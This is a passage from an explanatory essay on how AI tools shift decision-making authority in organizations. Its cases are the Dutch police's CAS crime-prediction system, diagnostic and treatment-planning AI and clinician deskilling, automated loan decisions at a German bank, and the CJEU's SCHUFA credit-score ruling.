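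Lauren Waardenburg, Anastasia Sergeeva and Marleen Huysman began following these staff in October 2016. Their 2018 chapter covers the first 23 months, with 410 hours of observation and 18 interviews. Their 2022 article, *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, covers 31 months. Waardenburg's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, includes a version of the article and gives the totals as 565 hours of observation and 33 interviews. The two sets of figures overlap because they come from the same fieldwork in one large city.

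### From crime reports to a heat map

The Crime Anticipation System (CAS) predicted where and when certain crimes were most likely to happen. A data scientist whom the researchers call Dennis led its development within the police, inspired by the American program PredPol. National police management wanted an in-house system to avoid sharing sensitive data with outsiders and to control what went into the model. CAS left out data on individuals to prevent profiling.

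CAS divided the country into squares of 125 by 125 meters and the week into blocks of four hours. For each square, the data scientists compiled three years of history at two-week intervals. The 2018 chapter mentions 50 variables, while the thesis reports 47 used for prediction. Of those 47, 19 described the population, such as the average house price, and 28 described past crime, such as the time since the last burglary. Each record also included whether the crime in question had occurred within a two-week period.

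From these records, a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, learned a weight b for each variable x. It added the weighted variables into a score z and converted the score into a probability p:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

A score of −3 corresponds to a probability of about 5 percent, and a score of −2 to about 12 percent. Squares above certain thresholds appeared in color on a heat map, with darker colors for higher probabilities. The model covered "high-impact" crimes such as burglary, car theft and robbery, which people report often enough to supply plenty of data.

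### The staff who got the job

Police managers rarely looked at the map. One told an officer who worked with CAS, "You lost me at http." Dennis did not expect patrol officers to study it either, because he thought the police selected people who would rather act than think. Someone therefore had to turn the map into advice.

The police chose their information officers to explain the map. These were back-office staff who searched databases when others asked. According to Dennis, they would collect the data, put a staple in it and give it to their boss. One information officer called the department a shelter for police officers with back problems or illnesses. The police renamed them intelligence officers and added interpretation to their job description.

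In 2015, the data scientists tested CAS in five large cities. Evaluators from the police academy then proposed that intelligence officers adjust the predictions to local changes, add background information, and explain why a crime was likely. The data scientists agreed, but saw no need for the officers to understand the model. One data scientist said the officers "just get the maps". The officers therefore became responsible for explaining predictions without knowing how the model produced them.

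### Messengers, interpreters and curators

Waardenburg describes three roles that the intelligence officers at one station took on in turn. They started as messengers, who passed on whatever the model produced. To compile a weekly overview, they had to click through 42 time blocks for each of four types of crime, or 168 selections in all. They did not know which predictions mattered, so they typed all of them into a Word document, in entries such as "burglary, Monday, between 12:00 and 16:00" followed by the neighborhood. They assumed that the managers probably knew the reasons behind the predictions.

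The managers did not know the reasons, and they found the lists too long. One of them, Rudy, said managers were quick to ignore predictions that were too broad. The model's output reached them almost unaltered but had little influence on their decisions.

The intelligence officers then became interpreters, and tried to learn more about both the model and police work. They asked the data scientists for a tool that would show why a square had turned red, but received only a list of the variables. One intelligence officer said that even the top three variables behind each prediction would help. Another, Fred, said his advice would depend on the reason for a prediction. If CAS predicted burglaries because many had already happened in an area, he could recommend patrols. If it predicted them because the residents were wealthy, he would rather advise the police to warn residents to improve their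 locks.

The intelligence officers searched the police databases for clues and noticed that CAS often predicted burglaries in the morning, which looked like a flaw. When residents had been out all day, the burglary report gave a period such as 8:00 to 18:00, and CAS apparently used only the start of it. The intelligence officers suggested a different calculation, but the data scientists insisted that theirs was the only scientifically proven method. When an intelligence officer reported that CAS was predicting car burglaries where cars were not allowed, Dennis replied that the location was a parking area.

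The intelligence officers had more success in learning about police work. They went through printed predictions with patrol officers and asked managers what they wanted to receive. Managers wanted as little as possible. The intelligence officers cut the average list from 28 time blocks to five and from 56 locations to two, and managers no longer saw the rest. The intelligence officers added details to the remaining predictions, such as outdated locks, a nearby rehabilitation center for ex-convicts, or the name and picture of a possible suspect.

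The intelligence officers sometimes dropped predictions for weak reasons. They deleted burglary predictions for areas with no burglaries the week before, although the model's three years of data might have given good grounds for predicting one after a quiet week. Waardenburg and colleagues report that in November 2017, an intelligence officer named Louisa had to choose between two hotspots that CAS often predicted and two it had never shown before. She and her colleague Ben picked the new ones because patrol officers would get bored with the same places.

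The managers liked the shorter, more specific advice. In the same period, the station won a national award for the largest drop in burglaries, 47 percent in a year. Managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm and invited the intelligence officers to present their advice for about 20 minutes at the start of management meetings. Waardenburg points out that the drop may have had other causes, such as criminals moving from burglary to cybercrime. Even if the new routine reduced burglaries, the figure doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the intelligence officers' choices.

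As curators, the intelligence officers largely set CAS aside. They had the local IT desk build an Excel tool for labeling and searching crime reports. It calculated the usual times of past crimes in a way they could follow, but it made no predictions. Wendy, an intelligence officer, said they now spotted a problem first and then checked whether CAS supported their judgment. Their presentation shrank to a single slide that gave no source for its advice. One such slide recommended alcohol and drug tests for road users at certain places on weekend nights.

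The head of the intelligence department told his staff not to bother managers with which tools they had used, and the managers did not ask. They checked their phones during the presentations and then usually followed the advice. According to Waardenburg, the managers never noticed that the intelligence officers had replaced the model's predictions with their own.

### Whether the model was really impossible to explain

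*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* attributes the switch to an "impassable knowledge boundary" created by opaque machine learning. "Impassable" seems too strong for this model, which is a logistic regression. Its score is a sum, so software can compare a square with the average square and list the variables that raised its score the most. Such a list is close to the top three that the intelligence officer had asked for.

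Such a list would have told Fred whether a prediction came from past burglaries or from the wealth of the area, which he needed to know to choose between patrols and better locks. It would not have revealed the causes of crime. If a high average house price raised the score, burglars might have come for valuables or because the residents were out at work all day.

The obstacle was therefore at least partly organizational. The data scientists worked in another building, met the intelligence officers about twice a year, and believed their kind of knowledge should develop away from daily police work. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior lacks information because gathering it takes effort, whereas here the data scientists had the information but saw little reason to provide it. Waardenburg acknowledges that CAS was a relatively simple model and expects the problem to grow with deep learning,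 whose models have no short list of weights to read.

### Human judgment mistaken for machine objectivity

Patrol officers saw the intelligence officers' slides at briefings before their shifts. A slide could combine a prediction from CAS, the results of a database search and an intelligence officer's own opinion, without showing which was which. In June 2018, CAS predicted a high level of nuisance, and Louisa added a suspect she had found in the databases. Several officers objected that the man was a much tougher criminal and that it was ridiculous to watch him for nuisance. The commander ended the discussion by saying that the information came from the intelligence department, so there would surely be a reasonable link.

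Waardenburg and colleagues find it paradoxical that police officers increasingly believed the algorithm was superior to human judgment as the intelligence officers put more of their own judgment into the recommendations. One officer had heard how many variables CAS used and concluded that the machine "must really be a monster". Another, Harry, preferred the data to neighborhood officers' recommendations because he thought those officers were subjective and had their own agendas. He apparently did not know that intelligence officers sometimes chose hotspots to keep people like him interested.

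The editing may explain the paradox. The unedited map sometimes covered whole districts in hotspots or predicted car burglaries in places without cars. Anyone who saw it regularly would have had reason to doubt the model. The intelligence officers removed such predictions and added local details that made the rest more convincing. Police officers saw only the edited map, and they credited the model, although it was the part of the process they understood least.

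The evidence for this belief is limited. The 2018 chapter relies on a few interviews and on observation, and nobody measured officers' trust in the algorithm before and after the change. At the June briefing, the commander appealed to the intelligence department and did not mention the algorithm, so he may have trusted his colleagues rather than the algorithm. It is also unclear how widely patrol officers shared the belief, because Harry is a police officer in the chapter but a police manager in the thesis. Similarly, Ben says in the chapter that his interpretations help "police officers" do something with the output, but in the thesis he says almost the same about "police managers".

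### Who decided where the police went

Before CAS, neighborhood officers drew up to-do lists for patrols in their areas. After predictive policing arrived, these lists began to seem messy and random. Managers took over the lists and relied mainly on intelligence officers for what to include. Commanders also had to meet an intelligence officer every morning before the briefing to hear which crimes, places and times to emphasize. The neighborhood officers thus lost some real authority to managers and intelligence officers.

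| Decision | Who shaped it |
| --- | --- |
| Which crimes, variables and thresholds the map used | Dennis and his team, within limits set by national management and data rules |
| Which predictions reached managers, and with what explanation | Intelligence officers |
| Which problems to raise once CAS had faded into the background | Intelligence officers |
| How long and detailed the advice should be | Police managers |
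| Where to send patrols and specialized teams | Police managers, who usually followed the intelligence officers' advice |

Dennis determined what could appear on the map. His influence on patrols shrank as the intelligence officers deleted more predictions. He seems not to have minded, since he said the stations knew best about the details of crime. The managers had formal authority over patrols throughout and could have rejected any recommendation, but they had asked for as little information as possible, which left them few grounds for rejecting one. The intelligence officers had no formal authority over patrols, but they came to hold much of the real authority through agenda control.

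The model never had much real authority at this station. Managers ignored its predictions when they received them unedited, and by the time managers were acting on the advice, intelligence officers had edited or replaced the predictions. As at the telecom company, a low override rate would have made the model look more powerful than it was. Comparing the slides with the original map would have corrected that impression and measured the intelligence officers' agenda control.

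Other stations may have gone through something similar. Waardenburg attended regional and national gatherings of intelligence officers, who by the end of the fieldwork agreed that they needed to replace predictions with their own judgments. She does not estimate how many stations did so. She had become so close to the department that she showed new intelligence officers how to use CAS, and her account may reflect the officers' view of their own importance.

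### The end of CAS

The police extended CAS to the whole country in 2019. According to *Predictive policing*, an article on two Dutch prediction tools, this made the Netherlands the first country to use predictive policing nationwide. The police later simplified the model, dropping neighborhood statistics such as income after 2022. The final version estimated risk from recent incidents and the number of known suspects living nearby.

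The Dutch police decided after an evaluation to phase out CAS from December 1, 2025, according to *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, an entry in the government's public Algorithm Register. After the newspaper NRC reported this in February 2026, a member of parliament asked the justice minister to explain. In answers published by the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2026), the minister acknowledged that the exact operational value of CAS was unclear, although it had helped several police teams. CAS no longer met the police's standards for algorithms, and fixing its shortcomings would have taken more effort than it was worth.

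The police had used CAS for about ten years by then. The minister attributed part of the uncertainty to the difficulty of measuring prevention in general. The intelligence officers' substitutions would have made measurement even harder, because crime figures from a station like theirs reflected the advice managers received, whether or not it came from CAS.

The minister also assured parliament that CAS made predictions only about areas, not people, and that the police always needed further information and a human judgment before acting on them. This accurately describes the software, since the police had kept data on individuals out of the model to prevent profiling. At the station in the study, however, the officers who explained the map sometimes exercised that judgment by adding a suspect's name to a prediction.

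## Diagnostic AI in hospitals: doctors who ignored it, questioned it or came to depend on it

The Dutch intelligence officers received predictions without reasons and had little to check them against. Diagnostic AI often gives doctors no reasons either, but a doctor can usually look at the patient's scan and form her own opinion. Whether that opinion still determines the diagnosis depends on how much time she has, what else she can see in the scan, and whether she has kept her skill at reading scans.

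### Three radiology departments in 2019

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at a teaching hospital in a large US city. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours watching the radiologists make over 1,000 diagnoses. The study is now dated because its tools were far weaker than today's radiology AI, which Knowable Magazine describes as matching or exceeding physicians' performance.

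Each of the three departments in the study used a different tool. Radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result, which came without an explanation and in most cases differed from theirs.

In the chest department, the tool circled possible lung nodules (small growths that may be cancerous) on CT images. It often circled spots the radiologist had passed over. The radiologists zoomed in on each circle, changed the contrast, compared older scans and scrolled through the neighboring slices to distinguish nodules, which end abruptly, from blood vessels, which continue from slice to slice. One doctor who got three unexpected circles rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. When the tool was down one afternoon, another doctor put her case aside to wait for it, and only reluctantly wrote her report without it.

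The breast department's tool put shapes on a mammogram wherever it detected signs of cancer. The radiologists there evaluated more than 100 patients a day, at under three minutes each. They glanced at the unexpected marks and dismissed most of them as false alarms. A missing mark didn't sway them either. One radiologist explained that you couldn't skip the biopsy of a worrying spot just because the software hadn't marked it.

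Pediatric radiologists estimated children's bone age by comparing an X-ray of the hand with textbook images for each year of age. Their AI tool entered a bone age in years and months into the draft report, along with a verdict of normal or abnormal. In one case, a doctor judged a boy's bone age to be between 8 and 9, while the tool put it close to 10. She checked the X-ray against the textbook again, found nothing new, and kept her answer. In published studies, the tool had agreed with radiologists in over 95 percent of cases, but only on whether a bone age was normal, a much coarser judgment than an age in years and months.

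Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons why only the chest radiologists examined the results closely:

- **Usefulness:** The chest radiologists worried about overlooking a nodule among hundreds of similar white spots, and the tool pointed to candidates. Breast radiologists found it hardest to decide whether a spot was malignant, and an unexplained mark did not help with that. The pediatric radiologists had felt fairly sure of their answers until the tool contradicted them.
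- **Time:** All three departments were busy, but the pressure was extreme in breast imaging.
- **Other evidence:** A CT scan offers many slices and settings to explore, whereas a hand X-ray is a single image.

The departments differed in all these respects at once, so the study cannot show which mattered most. The hospital could have tested the last one by installing a tool that developers already had for showing which parts of an X-ray most influenced the bone-age result.

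According to Lebovitz and colleagues, using a tool without examining its results is close to automation, even with a doctor present. That is true when doctors accept the results blindly, but in nearly all the examples from the breast and pediatric departments, the doctors kept their own answers, so the tools had almost no real authority. The chest tool had more influence, but the radiologists using it kept real authority because they could tell good suggestions from bad ones. It is unknown whether ignoring the breast tool helped or harmed patients, because the radiologists rarely learned about long-term outcomes.

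### "Intuition rust" in cancer treatment

Doctors who check a tool carefully at first may not keep doing so. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of a North American hospital system that had just introduced AI for planning radiation treatment. The software, which the paper calls RadPlan, came from an outside vendor. It drafted plans to deliver enough radiation to control a tumor while sparing nearby healthy tissue, and clinicians could then adjust the drafts.

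The 42 participants were radiation oncologists (the doctors in charge of treatment), medical physicists, dosimetrists (who design the treatment plans) and hospital administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 think-aloud sessions, in which people described their reasoning as they worked.

Planning became 15 percent faster and the plans improved slightly. But one dosimetrist who used to draft three or four plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing RadPlan's version. A senior oncologist said he used to sense immediately when something was wrong with a complex plan, but now did so less often. "My intuition is rusting," he told the researchers, who use the term "intuition rust" for this gradual dulling of expert judgment.

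The hospital's metrics didn't capture the change because they measured only the speed of planning and the quality of finished plans, all with RadPlan running. If the dosimetrist approved an acceptable plan, the metrics didn't show that she hadn't drafted one herself. They also didn't measure how well people could plan without it. One administrator asked what the problem was if everything looked good.

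By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. The researchers informally asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI, and they took longer than they used to, but the article gives no times from before or after. Most of the evidence for lost skill is therefore self-reported. The article also quotes physicists numbered 13 and 14, although its table of participants lists only 12 physicists, which is a reason for some caution about its details.

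Ehsan and colleagues worked out safeguards with the participants under the headings "sense", "contain" and "recover". To sense a problem, the software would flag instant approvals and plans for which no colleague had recorded a reason. To contain it, the hospital would require either a second clinician's confirmation or a review with the AI switched off. To recover skills, staff would use some of the time the AI saved to plan by hand. The hospital would also keep a list of tasks never to automate and let clinicians override the AI without penalty. One oncologist already had a personal rule that three rubber-stamped cases in a row triggered a review without AI.

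During the study, the researchers also added a display to RadPlan that showed who had changed earlier plans, when and why. One oncologist said that in one month the team had caught 23 dose-limit violations that the AI had missed. This suggests that the clinicians could still correct the software, but nobody knows how many violations both they and the AI missed.

The safeguards remain untested, though 17 clinicians and software professionals in two further workshops applied them to imagined scenarios and expected them to help. Some participants valued the records as proof that the hospital still needed staff like them, and one team used the records to fend off a staff cut. These participants therefore had a reason to stress the software's faults but little reason to admit that their own skills had declined.

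### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, directly measured how well endoscopists perform without AI. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks possible growths on the screen. The standard measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of an endoscopist's colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

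Four Polish centers introduced the software in late 2021 for a trial in which it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, from 28.4 to 22.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 points). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed about the same.

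Other things changed at the centers too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, and the centers filled the open slots from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 74 percent more than in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The median age also fell from 62 to 59. Adenomas are much more common in older people, and the analysis adjusted for age only by whether patients were under 60. The two centers with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest drops, as one would expect if their first three months had been unusually good.

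With the AI on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, still below the 28.4 percent from before the AI was introduced. If the software helps, as it did in several trials, the rate should have risen. Either exposure to AI had made the endoscopists worse even when they were using it, or the patients and working conditions had changed. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

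Budzyń and colleagues argue that time alone would not explain the drop, because such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. But for the same reason, it is hard to believe that AI had erased their skills in three months. The researchers also suggest that the endoscopists became less focused and less motivated when working without AI, which is more plausible and would be easier to reverse.

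The closest thing to a replication is a Norwegian trial that Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, whether or not it was an adenoma.

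| Study and group | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval excludes a drop of more than about 24 percent in the odds, so a decline as large as the Polish one is unlikely on this measure. But the measure leaves out polyps under 5 millimeters, which may account for much of the Polish decline.

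Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline either. They analyzed 4,712 patients at a Japanese center that had AI in half its examination rooms. The endoscopists used both kinds of room throughout, so the software's effects are hard to isolate, as the researchers acknowledged in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026). Together, the Norwegian and Japanese results are evidence against a large, general loss of skill from colonoscopy AI. Budzyń and two of his coauthors have called their Polish study "hypothesis-generating".

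### How losing a skill moves authority

In the hospitals Barley studied, technologists gained a say over CT scans by learning to make them. Deskilling has the opposite effect, because a doctor who stops doing a task gradually loses the knowledge she needs to exercise her right to decide. She still signs the plan and may reject it, but she comes to resemble the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. An overloaded doctor can inform herself by taking an afternoon to study the case, but one who has lost the skill has to relearn it first.

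Reviewers can start to doubt their own judgment before they lose their skill. A physicist in the RadPlan study said, "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." He could still notice a possible error, as a reviewer should, but no longer trusted his judgment enough to be sure of acting on it.

Suppose 5 of every 100 plans from an AI tool are wrong. A skilled reviewer corrects four of them, so her catch rate (the share of wrong plans she corrects) is 80 percent and her override rate (the share of all plans she changes) is 4 percent. If her skill fades until she catches only one, her catch rate falls to 20 percent and her override rate to 1 percent. A hospital that counts only overrides could conclude that the tool has improved.

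A deskilled RadPlan user loses authority partly to the vendor's engineers and partly to patterns in the software that nobody chose, but not to any colleague. In colonoscopy, the doctor still decides what to remove, but the software influences what she notices, which is a weak form of agenda control. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had AI.

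None of these studies tested whether doctors who lose practice also become worse at catching the AI's errors. A detection rate with the AI off measures a slightly different ability, though the two must overlap, since an endoscopist who cannot spot an adenoma herself will not notice that the software has missed it. Sánchez's review of clinical studies, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), reports that doctors' accuracy fell sharply when AI suggestions were wrong. But those experiments concerned automation bias, which can affect doctors whose skills are intact.

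### Whether better results are worth the lost skill

A hospital might reasonably accept some deskilling if patients do better overall. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter responding to the Polish study, prefer the term "skill reallocation", because endoscopists who spend less effort spotting polyps can spend more on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about what they find. In their view, the shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or misleading. They recommend regular practice without AI and separate audits of performance with and without it.

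The best evidence for this position comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial whose results Sánchez summarizes. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each one. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, and their reading workload was 44 percent lower. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer, so the higher detection rate did not come from raising more false alarms.

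The final analysis also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings and may include some that radiologists missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the diagnosis of cancers that would never have caused harm. Its published outcomes also don't show how well the radiologists would read mammograms without the AI after years of reading fewer of them. Even so, a hospital would need evidence of a substantial loss of skill to justify giving up gains of this size.

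The case is weaker in colonoscopy. In an earlier trial that Sánchez cites, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. Two more recent randomized trials found less benefit. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (2026), AI did not significantly raise the rate at centers where it was already high. It helped junior endoscopists, but most of the additional adenomas were tiny. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* (2026) reports no benefit among highly experienced endoscopists. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), no randomized trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. The review also found more removals of harmless polyps with AI.

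Budzyń and colleagues add that deskilling could make AI look better in trials than it is. If endoscopists who alternate between AI and unaided work become careless when unaided, the comparison group does worse than it would have before AI. In the Polish data, the detection rate with AI was about 3 percentage points higher than the unaided rate after AI was introduced, but about 3 points lower than the unaided rate before. For experienced endoscopists, even a modest loss of skill could therefore cancel the benefit.

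Keeping real authority with doctors does not guarantee better care either. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that chance could explain, while the model alone scored 92 percent. The doctors stayed in charge of the diagnosis but made little use of a tool that outperformed them.

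In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol propose clearly separating the work of AI from that of radiologists, rather than having doctors check every result. Rajpurkar says that medicine is "stuck between distrust and dependence". Doctors would lose practice even faster in any tasks left entirely to the software. But a hospital would have to decide openly which tasks to hand over, whereas nobody at the hospital that introduced RadPlan decided that its clinicians should stop drafting alternative plans.

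## Automated lending: staff who present decisions they cannot change

Doctors who use diagnostic AI can still reject its suggestions, even if some have lost the habit or the skill. Loan consultants at a large German bank lost that option in 2017, when the bank let software approve or refuse small loans on its own. The consultants still meet applicants and tell them the outcome, so a customer may well believe the consultant made the decision.

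### From granting loans to entering data

Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, call the bank Main Finance and the software CleverLoan. During 2019 they interviewed 39 loan consultants, 14 of the bank's managers and 11 people at CleverLoan's supplier. The software handles loans of up to $100,000, mostly unsecured loans for things like cars, vacations and home improvements.

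Consultants used to make loan decisions. An earlier tool from the same supplier only recommended a decision, which they could change or ignore. But online banks were offering cheaper loans in days rather than weeks, and Main Finance blamed its high default rate on consultants' inconsistent judgments. It also had too few qualified consultants and too many front-desk staff. With software making the decisions, front-desk staff could do the consultants' job.

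Strich and colleagues illustrate the change with a customer named Tim, who wants $80,000 to renovate his house. His consultant, Sarah, has known him for years. Under the old process, she notices that he sometimes overdraws his account and still owes money to another bank, but she approves the loan because of their relationship. With CleverLoan, she enters his details, clicks a button and learns within minutes that the software has rejected him. Tim offers to pay a higher interest rate, but she cannot accept. The example also partly supports management's complaint, since a personal relationship is a poor reason to approve a loan.

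The experienced consultants felt demoted. "Now I feel more like a data entry assistant," one said. Colleagues who had come from the front desk had the same job description and did the same work, but they felt promoted. They did not make the lending decisions, so they did not have to fear making a bad one. When a customer objected to a refusal, they could show the decision on the screen and end the discussion. If they did not understand something, they asked the supplier through a live chat instead of admitting it to a colleague.

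The experienced consultants put more effort into the work the software had left them, such as selling savings plans and contacting customers who had applied for loans elsewhere. Some also falsified applications. They had worked out that CleverLoan tended to refuse people who had recently moved to Germany but did not verify how long they had lived there, so a consultant could turn a refusal into an approval by changing one year of residence to two.

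This gave the consultants back a little real authority, but only where they had guessed a rule correctly and nobody intervened. The supplier's software detected such changes. The supplier's former chief executive said the company usually tolerated them from a single consultant but responded when it found a cluster of cases in one branch. The supplier therefore decided how much leeway the bank's employees had.

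### Who decides on the loans

CleverLoan adjusts its lending criteria as it learns from customers' repayments, but people at the supplier have to approve any new criterion. After the refugee crisis of 2015, the data indicated that recent arrivals were more likely to default. The supplier's management board approved a rule under which CleverLoan refused anyone who had lived in Germany for less than six months.

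Only a few people at the supplier know how the algorithms work, and they don't share this knowledge with the consultants or managers at Main Finance. The managers have formal authority over the bank's lending and could presumably end the contract. But they can hardly judge whether a particular criterion makes sense for their customers, so they are in the position of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior, and much of the real authority over small loans has passed to the supplier.

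The radiologists at Suburban kept their formal authority when technologists took over the scanner, but Main Finance's management openly took away its consultants' formal authority as well as their practical authority. Everyone at the bank knew that the consultants no longer made the decisions, and only the customers had reason to think they still did.

Strich and colleagues report that default rates fell and profitability rose, but they give no figures. They also do not report how many applicants CleverLoan turned down, and a bank can reduce defaults by refusing more people. The bank's staff would not easily notice if the software refused the wrong applicants. Newcomers never learn to judge a loan, and Strich and colleagues warn that errors may go undetected as a result.

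### Explaining a decision made by software

Experts who cannot change a decision may still need their clients to accept it. *'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) compares how experts handled this at a bank, a plant-breeding company and a consumer goods firm. The bank is almost certainly Main Finance, since both are German, have the same number of employees and handed loan decisions to AI in the same year. The article adds evidence about how customers reacted, but not a second, independent case of consultants losing control.

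Between 2018 and 2025, the researchers observed work for about 31 days at the bank, 170 at the plant breeder and 180 at the consumer goods firm. They also held 70 interviews and informal conversations at the bank and 23 interviews at the plant breeder. For the consumer goods firm, the article's text gives a total of 46, but its table adds up to 56.

At the bank, the software produced a page of reasons for each refusal. Consultants often found these baffling, such as an "unstable financial situation" for someone with a good income and no debts. They kept the screen turned away from the customer and made up reasons that sounded more plausible, such as a new income threshold. "How should the customer know?" one consultant said. Mayer and colleagues call this practice "masking".

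In one meeting, a consultant blamed the customer's credit history. The customer replied that he had no outstanding debts, and the consultant insisted that there must be an entry he didn't know about. Customers seldom argued further, because they assumed the consultant knew best, but some thought of trying another bank. An invented reason can also lead customers to check the wrong records, for example when the software refuses someone because of a typing error in his income and the consultant blames his credit history.

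Seed sorters at the plant breeder used to judge seeds by eye and by hand. An AI system now examines X-ray and other images of each seed and sorts it immediately, so nobody can reverse the decision. The sorters had to explain the results to supply chain managers, who chose which buyers received which seeds. At first they masked too, citing the seeds' color whether or not it was the reason. But they dealt with the same managers all the time, and the managers complained that "color" did not help them decide where to send a batch.

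The sorters responded by studying the images and running small research projects on how features in them related to growth in the field. They could then tell a manager, for example, that some seeds in a batch might come up late. Managers began to rely on the sorters when deciding where to send seeds and when answering buyers' complaints. Mayer and colleagues call this "enhancing". Their evidence shows that managers found the explanations useful, but not that the explanations were correct, since a feature that predicts slow growth may not be the reason the model rejected a seed.

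Recruiters at the consumer goods firm welcomed the AI because senior managers had never thought much of their judgment. From mid-2018, the software scored applicants on personality traits. Recruiters no longer saw résumés, and clicked a "filter out" button to reject anyone below a preset threshold. Senior managers interviewed the remaining candidates, and recruiters showed them the candidates' scores. The managers were impressed at first, but soon wanted to know whether a score of 59 was good or bad.

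The recruiters then spent four months with the developers designing an automatic report on each candidate. They wrote the descriptions of the scores and chose which groups of employees to use as benchmarks. The report highlighted a candidate's weak traits and suggested interview questions about them. Managers asked these questions and cited the scores when they argued for a candidate. The recruiters played down their own part in the report to make it look objective.

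### What the experts kept

Mayer and colleagues conclude that the seed sorters and the recruiters strengthened their authority, at least for a time, while the loan consultants undermined theirs. They mean authority over clients, which depends on whether clients accept what an expert tells them, and an expert can have a lot of it without controlling the decision.

| Experts | Decision they lost | What they kept or gained | Real authority? |
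| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loan consultants | Whether to lend, and on what terms | Some customers' belief that they know the reasons | Only the appearance, apart from falsified entries |
| Seed sorters | Which seeds to keep | A say in where batches go and how to answer complaints | Yes, but over these other decisions |
| Recruiters | Which applicants to reject | Influence over what managers ask and how they compare candidates | Some, through agenda control over hiring |

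None of the groups regained the decision it had lost. The seed sorters came closest. One of them said they were responsible for validating the models when buyers complained, which may give them some influence over how the machines sort in future. The recruiters' gain is less secure, because their influence is hidden in a report that the firm can keep producing without them.

### When a credit score counts as the decision

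CleverLoan checks applicants' records with SCHUFA, a private German company that supplies lenders with credit information and scores. SCHUFA was also involved in a legal dispute about who decides on a loan. It had sent a lender negative information about a woman, called OQ in the court papers, and the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some entries. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

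That last point mattered because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that EU or national law authorizes with safeguards, or to which the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. SCHUFA had none of these duties if the lender was the only one that had made a decision.

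A German court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The judges checked three conditions:

- There must be a decision. The judges read this word broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
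- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring met this condition, because it was automated profiling.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the German court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

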